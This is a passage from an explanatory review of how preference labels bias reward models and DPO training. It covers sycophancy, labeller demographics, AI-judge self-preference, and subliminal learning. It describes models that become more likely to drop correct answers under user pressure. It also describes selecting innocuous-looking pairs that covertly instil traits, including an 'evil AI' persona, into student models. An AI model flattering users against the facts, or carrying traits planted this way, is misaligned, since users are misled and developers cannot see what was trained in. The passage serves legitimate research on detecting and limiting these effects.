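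Higher stakes also had opposite effects in the two datasets. The gap rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes claims in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people choose differently when voting for a favourite than when doing a labelling task. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the datasets also differ in their prompts and answers.

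Experiments mostly find that users like agreement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model's answers 9% higher in quality and reported a 13% higher likelihood of using it again for similar questions. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. Their choice would therefore be a misleading label for the quality of advice.

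*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), by contrast, found that participants, if anything, disliked a chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic than usual. According to the paper, this is consistent with companies having already matched their models to users' taste. People may well like some agreement but dislike too much, in which case the direction of the bias would depend on which answers a dataset compares. Even a small bias matters, because later optimisation against the reward model can amplify it.

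### Who the labellers are

The mix of labellers can also bias the labels. Suppose 60% of one group and 50% of another prefer the blunter of two answers. A pool split equally between the groups chooses the blunter answer 55% of the time, and a pool with 80% from the first group chooses it 58% of the time. Nobody can reweight the groups if the dataset doesn't record which group each labeller belonged to.

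Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, looked for such differences among 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them 27% more emotionally aware than liberals, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants. The regression estimates odds, so the 18% probably means that men had 18% lower odds of giving a higher toxicity rating, not that their ratings were 18% lower.

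All the prompts were about gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filtering, so group differences are probably larger here than they would be for recipes or spreadsheets. People within each group also disagreed a lot. Their agreement on toxicity ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so a labeller's group is a poor guide to any single rating.

The differences still affected training. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on each group's ratings. On emotional awareness, models trained on liberal participants' ratings improved by 5.0 percentage points more than those trained on conservative participants', and models trained on White participants' ratings improved by 4.7 points more than those trained on Black participants'. On toxicity, models trained on female participants' ratings improved by 3.4 points more than those trained on male participants'.

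Other studies find little effect of background. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose between two actions in everyday situations, with ten people for each, and their choices were consistent across demographic groups. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) found no relevant association between people's background and their judgments of texts. Background probably matters for some subjects and not for others, and a developer can't tell which from a dataset that has no information about its labellers.

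### Biases of AI labellers

When one AI model does all the labelling, its biases can affect every label. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their rewritten pairs to Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, all since superseded. The models chose the more sycophantic answer in about 75–85% of pairs, while people chose it in about half. A typical sycophantic version began, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!" The models also favoured vague answers much more than people did.

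The instructions given to an AI judge can contribute to inappropriate agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had AI judges turn values such as supportiveness and social harmony into grading criteria, then trained a small model with them. After 1,000 steps, the model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the criteria emphasised such a value than when they played it down. The researchers had picked 20 values out of 3,602 because they seemed likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. A developer who asks a judge to reward "empathy" therefore has reason to check for inappropriate agreement, but not to expect a large increase.

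AI judges also tend to favour their own writing, which matters whenever the labelling model wrote one of the answers. Detailed grading criteria don't remove this tendency, according to *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). To test one proposed explanation, that judges prefer text they find predictable, the researchers compared only highly predictable outputs. Self-preference remained clear on a set of coding tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 where 1 means none, but nearly disappeared on health questions, at 1.03. Judges favoured their own outputs more when they recognised them.

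Several teams now test for such biases by changing something irrelevant to an answer's quality. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) edits answers from a human-labelled dataset while trying to keep their quality the same. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for new biases, starting from a list of known ones. One such bias is that a judge rates the same text differently after reading that experts have polished it.

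People and models share some weaknesses. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both, so using people to check an AI judge could miss those errors. There is less evidence that AI labellers side with particular demographic groups. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) found that, in four labelling tasks, a model's agreement with people depended mainly on how much the people disagreed among themselves.

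### Finding preferences without choosing the features first

Most of these studies can find only the features that their researchers thought to test. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the features itself. It distinguishes two things:

- *Measurable preferences* are the ways in which the two answers in a pair differ. If both answers in every pair take a secular view, no number of labels can show whether people prefer secular or religious ones.
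- *Expressed preferences* are the differences that predict which answer labellers choose.

The method first turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. The difference $e_\Delta = e_A - e_B$ represents how answer A differs from answer B, but a human reader cannot interpret it.

A *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this difference for each pair from a few entries in a fixed list of features. Movva and colleagues used 32 features per dataset, with an average of four active per pair. The value $z_j$ of feature $j$ is positive if answer A has more of it, negative if answer B does, and zero if the feature doesn't apply. Larger lists mostly added near-duplicates and didn't improve predictions.

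To name each feature, the researchers had GPT-5 read five pairs with very high values and describe how the two answers differed, for example "uses emojis". They did this five times with different pairs. A smaller model then used each description to judge 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description whose judgments best matched the feature's values. They discarded features whose best description didn't match significantly, which left about 20 of the 32 in a typical dataset.

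The method has not used any labels up to this point, so a developer could run these steps on a set of answers before paying anyone to compare them, and find out whether the pairs differ in the ways that matter.

The last step is a regression for each feature:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell_\Delta\big)$$

Here $\ell_\Delta$ is the difference in word count, included so that a feature doesn't appear to predict the choice merely because it makes answers longer. The coefficient $\beta_j$ measures how strongly the feature predicts the choice at a given difference in length. Movva and colleagues convert it into a change in win rate, which is how much more often an answer should win when it has more of the feature than when its rival does.

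There is some evidence that the features are meaningful. Labellers gave reasons for some of their choices in Community Alignment, and the method never used those reasons. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the stated reason matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features chosen at random.

### What seven datasets measure and reward

Movva and colleagues applied the method to LMArena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM, PKU-SafeRLHF, Tulu 3 and a collection of Reddit comments. The Tulu 3 labels come from GPT-4o's ratings, so not all of this feedback is human, despite the paper's title.

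PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations about values, but they can measure different things. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment used a single model to write four answers that had to reflect diverse values, so these answers differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

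Formatting had some of the largest effects. Headings, lists and bold text raised an answer's win rate by 19 points in LMArena, and writing in prose instead of lists lowered it by 48 points in Community Alignment. Still, an estimated 18% of Community Alignment's labellers preferred prose, which could be estimated because the dataset links each choice to a numbered labeller. Preferences about formatting also varied with age, education and gender.

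Confident answers tended to win, but not everywhere.

| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Uses cautious, noncommittal framing | −21 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Expresses uncertainty instead of answering | −10 |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | Makes the answer depend on the user's circumstances | +1 |

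The HH-RLHF feature combines expressing honest doubt with dodging the question. Labellers may have objected only to the dodging, but a reward model could still learn to penalise both. Movva and colleagues note that this would fit earlier findings that training on HH-RLHF makes models overconfident.

Other preferences reversed between datasets. Flippant jokes helped answers win on Reddit and LMArena but hurt them in HH-RLHF. Developers often combine several datasets to train one model, so they may unknowingly train it on contradictory preferences.

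### What the features miss

The features are only correlated with people's choices, so they don't show why people chose an answer. In Community Alignment, answers that mentioned environmental sustainability had a win rate 34 points lower. In the examples the researchers read, sustainability had nothing to do with the request. One person asked for stylish outfits for a formal event and got advice on renting clothes to reduce waste. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the labellers described themselves as centrist or left-leaning.

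A reward model can learn a correlation in the preference labels without learning its cause. If labellers usually prefer answers that don't mention sustainability, the model may learn to give lower scores to answers that do, including when the user asks how to reduce their household's emissions. A correlation can therefore help predict what a model will learn even when it is a poor guide to what people want.

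The features also leave part of the labels unexplained. Movva and colleagues measured how well the features predicted the labels using AUC, which is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Averaged over five of the datasets, the features reached 0.672, while an ordinary, uninterpretable reward model reached 0.766. The features therefore captured about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

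This share was 93% for LMArena (0.700 against 0.716) but only 30% for HH-RLHF (0.587 against 0.789). The list of features accounts for nearly all of what is predictable in LMArena's votes but misses most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF. Answers may also have traits that no readable description would capture.

Some of the gaps result from the study's design. The researchers removed mathematics, programming and other questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. They also embedded the answers without the prompts. On average this reduced accuracy only slightly, but it makes agreement with a user's stated view hard to detect, because that view is in the prompt. Such agreement hardly appears in the published lists of features, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a preference for it in two of the same datasets.

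### When a preference counts as a bias

The largest effect in LMArena was a preference against refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, so a refusal would beat an otherwise comparable answer only about a third of the time. In the pairs where this feature was strongest, one answer usually declined a sexual, violent or otherwise objectionable request and the other fulfilled it. Voters almost always chose the one that fulfilled it.

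HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF show the opposite preference. Engaging with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points in HH-RLHF, and fulfilling harmful requests lowered it by 34 points in PKU-SafeRLHF. The labels alone cannot show whether LMArena's voters are biased against refusals or the labellers for the other two datasets are biased towards them.

Whether a preference label is correct depends on what it is for. LMArena's labels may be valid as a record of which answers the site's visitors like, but many of them are wrong for training a model to follow a company's safety policy. Even HH-RLHF's preference labels partly reflect an outside standard, because Anthropic asked some of its workers to identify the more harmful reply. Those workers' choices show that they could follow the instruction, but not necessarily which reply they would have wanted for themselves.

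Movva and colleagues adopted the safety standard and reversed the labels on the 1,000 LMArena pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. They trained a reward model on the changed dataset and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. Its accuracy on the safety questions was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original labels. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model trained on the original labels had learned to prefer unsafe answers. Accuracy on other subjects, including mathematics and instruction-following, changed no more than chance could explain.

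This improvement raised the score by 37 percentage points, to about five times the original, although the paper's abstract gives it as "+37%". The reward model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

Reversing the same labels also changed LMArena's ranking of chatbots. Sixteen of 30 models moved by at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, presumably because it had lost votes by refusing more often.

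The experiment is strong evidence that a small number of labels can change how a reward model scores refusals. But the researchers decided which labels to reverse using a safety standard similar to RewardBench 2's, so the experiment can't show that the standard is right. They also selected the pairs by the strength of the feature, without judging each request separately. In one of their published examples, the user asks for an interview with the only survivor of a plane crash, who burps and calls her memories of the others "juicy". The losing model declined because the scene implied harmful acts. A developer building a tool for comedy writers might want to keep the original label.

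## Effects that appear only in the dataset as a whole

Movva and colleagues could find the labels behind LMArena's preference against refusals because a refusal is easy to recognise. A reward model can also learn the wrong thing from a dataset in which every label is correct. Suppose 100,000 pairs are all labelled correctly, and the longer answer is better in half of them. If someone deletes the other half, a reviewer who reads the remaining 50,000 pairs one at a time will agree with every label, but a reward model could fit all of those labels by scoring answers on length alone.

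The pairs in that dataset share a feature that a program could detect by counting words. Since 2025, researchers have built datasets whose items share nothing a reader would be likely to notice, and models trained on them still acquired a particular trait.

### From number lists to preference pairs

In 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed that a language model can pick up a trait from data with no visible connection to it, and called this *subliminal learning*. They told one model, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those lists. The student answered "owl" more often than before when asked for its favourite animal. According to a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, the preference did not pass reliably from teacher to student when the two were built on different base models.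 GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception, probably because both come from the same checkpoint.

The owl-loving teacher wrote its own data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, got similar effects without writing any, by choosing pairs from an existing preference dataset. They start from a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message, such as "You really love owls." For each pair, they calculate how much this system prompt $s$ changes a model's leaning towards the chosen answer $y_w$ over the rejected answer $y_l$:

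$$w = \big[\log P(y_w \mid x,s) - \log P(y_l \mid x,s)\big] - \big[\log P(y_w \mid x) - \log P(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

$P$ is the probability that the model would write the answer. If the chosen answer is twice as probable as the rejected one without the system prompt and 2.2 times as probable with it, the score is ln(2.2/2) ≈ 0.1. The method, called logit-linear selection, keeps the highest-scoring pairs without changing their labels. A student model then trains on those pairs with DPO, without the system prompt.

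### Why tiny correlations add up

It isn't obvious why a pair of answers about spreadsheets should have anything to do with owls. Aden-Ali and colleagues' explanation starts from an imaginary table with a row for every system prompt and a column for every combination of a user's prompt and an answer. Each cell contains the logarithm of the answer's probability. Earlier measurements suggest that such tables are approximately *low-rank*. A list of about 10,000 numbers for each row and another for each column is enough to reconstruct much of the table, by multiplying the two lists item by item and adding the results:

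$$\log P(y \mid x,s) \approx \langle \phi(s), \psi(x,y) \rangle$$

Adding the owl prompt changes the row's list by $v = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ means no system prompt. A pair's score is then roughly the overlap between $v$ and the difference between its two answers:

$$w \approx \langle v,\; \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l) \rangle$$

Hardly any pair has an overlap of exactly zero. Most lean very slightly towards owls or away from them, whatever they are about.

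*Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (Syla and Li, 2026), lecture notes on a talk by one of the paper's authors, describes what happens in training. Each pair pushes the model's default list, $\phi(\varnothing)$, in the direction of the difference between the pair's two answers. If the sum of these pushes overlaps with $v$, the trained model behaves somewhat as if it had the owl prompt. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that training changes $\phi(\varnothing)$ but hardly changes $\psi$.

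Small pushes from individual pairs can add up to a large total. In a toy example, each pair pushes the model by one unit in a space of 10,000 dimensions, with only 0.01 of that push along the owl direction, about what chance would produce.

- In a random set of 25,000 pairs, about half push towards owls and half away. The total along the owl direction is typically about 0.01 × √25,000 ≈ 1.6.
- In a set of 25,000 pairs that all push towards owls, the total is 0.01 × 25,000 = 250. The remaining parts of the pushes point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel, which leaves a combined length of about √25,000 ≈ 158.

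Each selected pair is almost entirely about something other than owls, but together the pairs push the student model further towards owls than in all other directions combined, because their other effects largely cancel out. Reading the pairs one by one wouldn't reveal this, since half the pairs in the random set lean towards owls just as much. In real preference data, the other effects cancel less completely because most labels also favour clear and helpful answers, and the student learns that too.

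Aden-Ali and colleagues trained student models that showed a preference for particular animals or objects, replied in a foreign language, or took on the persona of an evil ruler. Syla and Li explain that the researchers first removed examples directly related to the target, and that students learned to reply in the foreign language from pairs written only in English. The effects also appeared when the student and the model that scored the pairs came from different model families. This fits the theory if $\psi$ is roughly the same across models, and it means the selected pairs transfer between models more readily than Cloud's number lists.

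### Sycophancy and misalignment from Tulu 2.5

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) applied the selection to traits more consequential than a love of owls. They used a small model, OLMo-2-1B, to score 740,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5, a large public preference collection, under two system prompts. One told the model to agree with the user no matter what, and the other told it that it was an evil AI that wanted humans to suffer. For each prompt, they trained OLMo-2-1B and four other models on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 3% of the pool. As a control, they trained the same five models on 25,000 random pairs.

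To measure sycophancy, they asked 500 factual questions in which the user tentatively suggested an answer, and compared the model's accuracy after right and wrong suggestions. To measure misalignment, they had GPT-4o grade replies to 35 open-ended questions. Models trained on the selected pairs showed more of the intended trait than either the original models or the control.

These labels are harder to call sound because Hu and colleagues cut every answer to its first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) before scoring. A label that is right about two complete answers can be arbitrary when applied to their openings. Even someone who had approved every pair in the published dataset would not have reviewed the text the students trained on.

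### Recovering a description of the trait

Hu and colleagues also developed a method, SALVE, that tries to recover the trait from the pairs alone. It searches for a system prompt that would explain the labels:

1. SALVE inserts 256 adjustable vectors where the system prompt would normally go. It keeps the model's weights fixed and tunes the vectors to make the DPO loss on the labels as low as possible. The result, a *soft prompt*, works like an instruction but people can't read it.
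2. With the soft prompt in place, SALVE asks the model to write out its system prompt in words.
3. Because the model often replies with something generic, SALVE builds the text one sentence at a time. It keeps four drafts and samples 16 possible next sentences for each. It then tries all 64 versions as real system prompts on 256 training pairs and keeps the four that fit the labels best.
4. After 12 rounds, it returns the best-fitting text it has found.

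Hu and colleagues give some theoretical support for this. They prove that when a teacher writes the data under a system prompt, no other system prompt fits the data better on average. Their result for selected preference pairs is weaker, because they replace each label with a probability calculated from the pair's score.

To test the recovered texts, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 read each one and predict five ways in which training on the data might change a model. A second call to the same model judged whether any of the five matched the real trait, and they repeated this ten times per text. For sycophancy, they ran SALVE three times on each of the five models, which produced 15 texts. Ten of these led to a correct prediction at least 60% of the time, and the other five did so at most 10% of the time. One successful text contained only a promise to compliment the user, followed by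 an unrelated remark about carbs. One of the unsuccessful texts contained an instruction to be mean.

For the random pairs, which serve as a control here too, SALVE almost always returned generic text with scores near zero, so it doesn't report sycophancy in every dataset. But the judge was given the correct trait and counted a success if any of five guesses matched it. Someone auditing an unfamiliar dataset wouldn't know which of several conflicting texts was right. Hu and colleagues tested SALVE only on datasets built to contain such an effect, and they caution that a single prompt may capture only the most prominent one.

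### Whether it happens without deliberate selection

The experiments above sorted preference pairs by their connection to owls, which no developer does in practice. They therefore show that labels that look sound can form a misleading dataset, but not that this is common.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary practice, from a study of OLMo 3, an openly documented language model. The researchers asked models 1,000 factual questions that every model answered correctly, then challenged each answer with one of 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" OLMo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before its DPO stage and 32% afterwards, although nobody had chosen the DPO data to encourage sycophancy.

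About half of the DPO data labels an answer from Qwen3-32B as better than one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. This rule is reasonable because the larger model usually writes better answers, but the larger model also gives in to pressure 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Blank and colleagues retrained OLMo 3 on this half alone, then again with every label reversed.

| Training | Share of correct answers abandoned under pressure |
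|---|---|
| Before DPO | 12% |
| Full DPO dataset | 32% |
| Larger model's answer always wins | 35% |
| Smaller model's answer always wins | 0.6% |

A reviewer reading these pairs would have concluded that the labels discourage sycophancy. Only 4% of the full dataset is multi-turn conversations, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 examples. An AI grader found agreement with the user in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer endorsed a false claim by the user, that answer was the rejected one about 89% of the time.

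Blank and colleagues then trained 15 models on answers from different pairs of teachers. The logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' rates. This is strong evidence that the student learns the difference between its teachers, including parts that don't show up in their answers to the prompts. The effect differs from logit-linear selection because the trait comes from which teachers wrote the answers, but the reversed labels show that the choice of winner determines whether the trait increases or decreases.

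Routine quality judgments had a smaller effect on sycophancy. GPT-4.1 made these judgments in the other large part of the OLMo 3 data, choosing between answers from 23 models. Training on that part alone produced less than half of the full increase. Blank and colleagues suggest that more capable models win more of these comparisons and also tend to be more sycophantic. In Tulu 3, whose labels come from GPT-4o's ratings, sycophancy fell slightly during the DPO stage. Sycophancy more than doubled when Blank and colleagues replaced the Tulu 3 answers with the two Qwen models' answers to the same prompts.

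Two attempts to find the pairs responsible for sycophancy in the OLMo 3 data largely failed. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs that an existing tracing method ranked as most responsible, but this had little effect on sycophancy. They also used logit-linear selection to pick the 25,000 most sycophantic pairs from the Qwen half. Training a student on these pairs with OLMo 3's normal settings made it no more sycophantic than training it on 25,000 random pairs, and the difference was under 3% in 24 students trained with other settings. The same selection method worked on Tulu 2.5.

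The toy sum suggests why a random subset behaves much like a selected one. If the same two models wrote nearly every pair, most pairs already lean in the same direction. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so a developer could delete more than 70% of the OLMo 3 data and still have the problem.

None of these studies tested the filters that developers commonly use, such as dropping duplicates or pairs on which labellers disagreed. A filter unrelated to a trait should behave like the random controls, which had little effect. A filter that correlates with a trait could shift the total, but how often this happens is unknown.

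### One labeller's habits

A single AI model that labels a whole dataset might also leave a consistent trace in its choices. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), using answers that expressed no trait themselves. A neutral student model wrote five number lists for each prompt. A judge model with a system prompt about loving cats, lions or pandas then labeled the lists, and the student was trained on those labels with DPO. A second copy of the student was trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped.

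The copy with normal labels leaned more towards the judge's animal than the swapped copy did on 82% of questions for cats and 96% for lions, but only 52% for pandas, which is close to chance. So one bit per pair can be enough to pass on a preference, at least for some animals.

But the researchers used a different method from ordinary AI labelling to get this judge's choices. They calculated how much the system prompt raised each list's probability, then labelled the list with the largest rise as chosen and the one with the smallest as rejected. This isolates the trait from everything else that affects a judge's opinion. When they had the same kind of judge compare two lists and state a choice, the figures fell to 0% for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas, so the preference moved in the wrong direction, if it changed at all. A judge that already had the preference from earlier training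 gave mixed results. So there is little evidence so far that an AI labeller passes on unrelated traits through ordinary written verdicts.

### Training settings change the effect

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argued that the original number-list effect depends on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. Feng, Springer and colleagues disputed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), finding that training the whole model also passes on the trait if the student sees enough different examples. With 25,800 number lists, a student trained this way named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest LoRA. With 500,000 lists, training the whole model also produced a strong preference.

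Feng and colleagues also repeated logit-linear selection on ordinary preference data. With pairs from SHP, a student barely acquired a preference for owls when $\beta$, the strength of DPO's KL penalty, was 0.02. Raising $\beta$ from 0.04 to 0.16 made the effect stronger, and pairs from Stack Exchange gave the same pattern. This is surprising because a stronger penalty is supposed to keep the student closer to its starting model. They suggest that the penalty favours simple changes, and that a general preference for owls is a simpler way to fit the labels than memorising thousands of separate choices. They studied mostly simple preferences, so a strong penalty may still limit more complex ones.

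An audit therefore can't predict the outcome from the data alone, because the same 25,000 pairs may change one student model a great deal and another hardly at all.

### What is known about separate reward models

Nearly all of these experiments train the policy directly on the pairs. Blank and colleagues tried six alternatives to DPO and found at least as much sycophancy with each, but those methods also learn from pairs without a separate reward model. Training only on the chosen answers increased sycophancy less than half as much as DPO did.

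*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026) comes closer to the standard procedure by training the student with a reward. The student wrote lists of numbers or invented words, a judge scored each list, and training made the higher-scoring lists more likely. The student never saw anything the judge wrote. Kim and Choi compared judges that preferred different animals across 46 usable combinations of student, judge, list type and animals. In 17 of them, the student's preference shifted towards its judge's animal. In two of these 17, they removed only the part of the score on which the two judges differed, and the shift disappeared.

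The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and the student's answers rarely changed. Kim and Choi detected no shift with judges from another model family, or with larger judges from the student's own family. They also tried judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. By the end of training, the student's preference had shifted in six of 12 combinations, though in two of those it moved away from the judge's.

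Their score was the probability that the judge would have written the list, not the output of a reward model trained on preference labels. Such a model learns from the same differences between answers as DPO does, so weak correlations could plausibly add up in it too. But Aden-Ali and colleagues' theory is about the probabilities of answers, which a reward model doesn't produce. Any hidden leaning would also have to affect the reward model's scores for new answers before it could influence the policy. One could test this directly by training one reward model on Hu and colleagues' 25,000 sycophantic pairs and another on their random pairs, then comparing how the two score flattering and honest answers to the same questions.

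## How label errors change the reward model

Ordinary labelling errors affect the reward model more directly than hidden correlations do, because the model learns how often labellers choose one answer over another, and errors change that frequency.

### Random flips shrink the gaps between scores

Suppose that labellers who made no mistakes would choose A over B with probability $P$, and that every label has the same chance $e$ of recording the opposite choice. The labels then show A as the winner with probability

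$$\tilde P = (1-e)P + e(1-P) = (1-2e)P + e$$

If $P$ is 0.9 and the flip rate $e$ is 0.2, A wins 74% of the recorded labels. The Bradley-Terry score gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) ≈ 1.05, but A still scores higher, as it does at any flip rate below one half. At one half, the labels split evenly for every pair, so they contain no information about which response is preferred.

Label errors shrink the reward gap most for strong preferences. If 20% of labels are flipped, no answer can win more than 80% of its labels, so no gap can exceed ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The gap for a 99% preference falls from 4.60 to 1.35, while the gap for a 60% preference falls only from 0.41 to 0.24. The reward model still ranks a mediocre answer above a terrible one, but it underestimates the difference.

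Uniform flips also preserve the ranking when there are many answers and the scores follow the Borda count, as they do under Siththaranjan and colleagues' assumptions. This is because the flips multiply each answer's average chance of beating the others by $1-2e$ and then add $e$.

Random flips shrink the preferred response's lead, which makes it harder to detect, so each label is less informative. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) calculate in *Provably Robust DPO* that a training method that corrects for flips needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to give the same guarantee as clean data, where $e$ is the flip rate. If 16% of labels are wrong, which is one interpretation of the usual 73% agreement between labellers, the factor is about 2.2. At 40% it is 25. This is the best theoretical argument that most label error is harmless, because a developer with twice as many labels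 as it needs can tolerate a 15% flip rate, as long as the flips are random.

### Some kinds of pair attract more errors

The argument weakens when the flip rate varies between pairs. Suppose 80% of people prefer the first answer in one pair, but 30% of the labels are flipped. The first answer then wins 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.3 = 62% of the labels. In another pair, 70% of people prefer the first answer and no labels are flipped. The reward model still picks the right winner in both pairs, but it learns a gap of 0.49 for the stronger preference, where the true gap is 1.39, and 0.85 for the weaker one, which is correct.

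This matters when two qualities compete. Suppose that people prefer accurate answers to inaccurate ones 80% of the time and friendly answers to curt ones 70% of the time. Labellers mix up the accurate and the inaccurate answer in 30% of pairs, but they always recognise a friendly tone. If the effects of accuracy and tone add up, a curt, accurate answer should score 1.39 − 0.85 = 0.54 points higher than a friendly, inaccurate one, and 63% of people would choose it. The reward model instead scores the friendly answer 0.36 points higher.

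Asking labellers to compare those two answers directly wouldn't fix the problem. With the same 30% rate of confusion, they would choose the accurate answer only about 47% of the time. The ranking reverses because accuracy is harder to see than tone, even though nobody in this example prefers inaccurate answers.

### A shared bias becomes part of the score

Now suppose that labellers respond to an answer's quality $q$ and also to a feature $f$ that shouldn't count, such as its length:

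$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(q(A) - q(B) + b\,[f(A) - f(B)]\big)$$

The Bradley-Terry loss is smallest when the reward model's score is $q + b f$, up to an additive constant, so the score includes the labellers' bias. Unlike a uniform flip rate, this bias can change which answer in a pair scores higher. If labellers' preference for length adds 0.20 points to the longer answer, as in the earlier example of a 55% chance of choosing it, a short answer that should score 0.10 points higher than a longer one will score 0.10 points lower.

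Unbiased labellers who sincerely valued length would have produced the same labels, so no method can separate $q$ from $bf$ using the labels alone.

### Losses that allow for flips

Researchers have designed replacements for the Bradley-Terry loss that aim to undo the effect of random flips. Let $L(y_w, y_l)$ be the ordinary loss for a recorded label and $L(y_l, y_w)$ the loss if the label were the other way round. Chowdhury and colleagues' robust loss is

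$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l) - e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

Averaged over random flips, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on the clean label. Suppose the reward model scores the better answer two points higher. The ordinary loss is then 0.13 for a correct label and 2.13 for a flipped one. With $e$ = 0.2, the robust loss is −0.54 for a correct label and 2.79 for a flipped one. Since 80% of labels are correct, the average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79 ≈ 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss without flips. In the first example, the robust loss raises the gap from 1.05 back to 2.20.

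An older alternative, the conservative loss, adds the two terms instead of subtracting one from the other:

$$\bar L = (1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l) + e\,L(y_l,y_w)$$

This keeps the reward model from becoming too confident about any single label, which helps when most pairs have only one. But it shrinks the gaps further. With the same 20% of labels flipped, the gap that should be 2.20 falls to about 0.59.

Chowdhury and colleagues designed the robust loss for DPO and extended it to separate reward models. They tested both versions on film reviews, flipping 40% of the labels and using an existing program's rating of how positive each review was as the true reward. Policies trained with a separate reward model reached an average true reward of 0.78 when that model used the ordinary loss, 0.87 with the conservative loss and 0.94 with the robust loss, compared with 0.99 for clean labels.

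The researchers chose the flip rate in that test. Developers don't know theirs, and the correction is sensitive to a wrong guess. If the true flip rate is 20% and A wins 74% of the labels, the robust loss gives these results:

| Assumed flip rate | Implied true preference for A | Score gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 74% | 1.05 |
| 10% | 80% | 1.39 |
| 20% (correct) | 90% | 2.20 |
| 25% | 98% | 3.89 |
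| 30% | 110%, which is impossible | Grows without limit |

The correction can also erase real disagreement. If 84% of people prefer A, 16% prefer B and nobody makes mistakes, a developer who assumes a 16% flip rate will treat the preference for A as unanimous.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, which means trying several values and keeping the one that does best on labels left out of training. But those labels normally contain the same flips, so the gap that predicts them best is the shrunken 1.05. A developer who selects for accurate probabilities will therefore tend to choose no correction. Choosing the right rate requires some cleaner labels, which a dataset of unverifiable labels doesn't supply.

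### Symmetric losses do without the flip rate

Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, avoid having to know the rate. Let $z$ be the number of points by which the reward model puts the recorded winner ahead. A loss $\ell$ is *symmetric* if

$$\ell(z) + \ell(-z) = K$$

for some constant $K$. One example is the sigmoid loss, $\ell(z) = 1/(1+e^z)$, for which $K$ is 1. (The $e$ in that formula is the mathematical constant, not the flip rate.) When a share $e$ of labels is flipped, the average loss becomes

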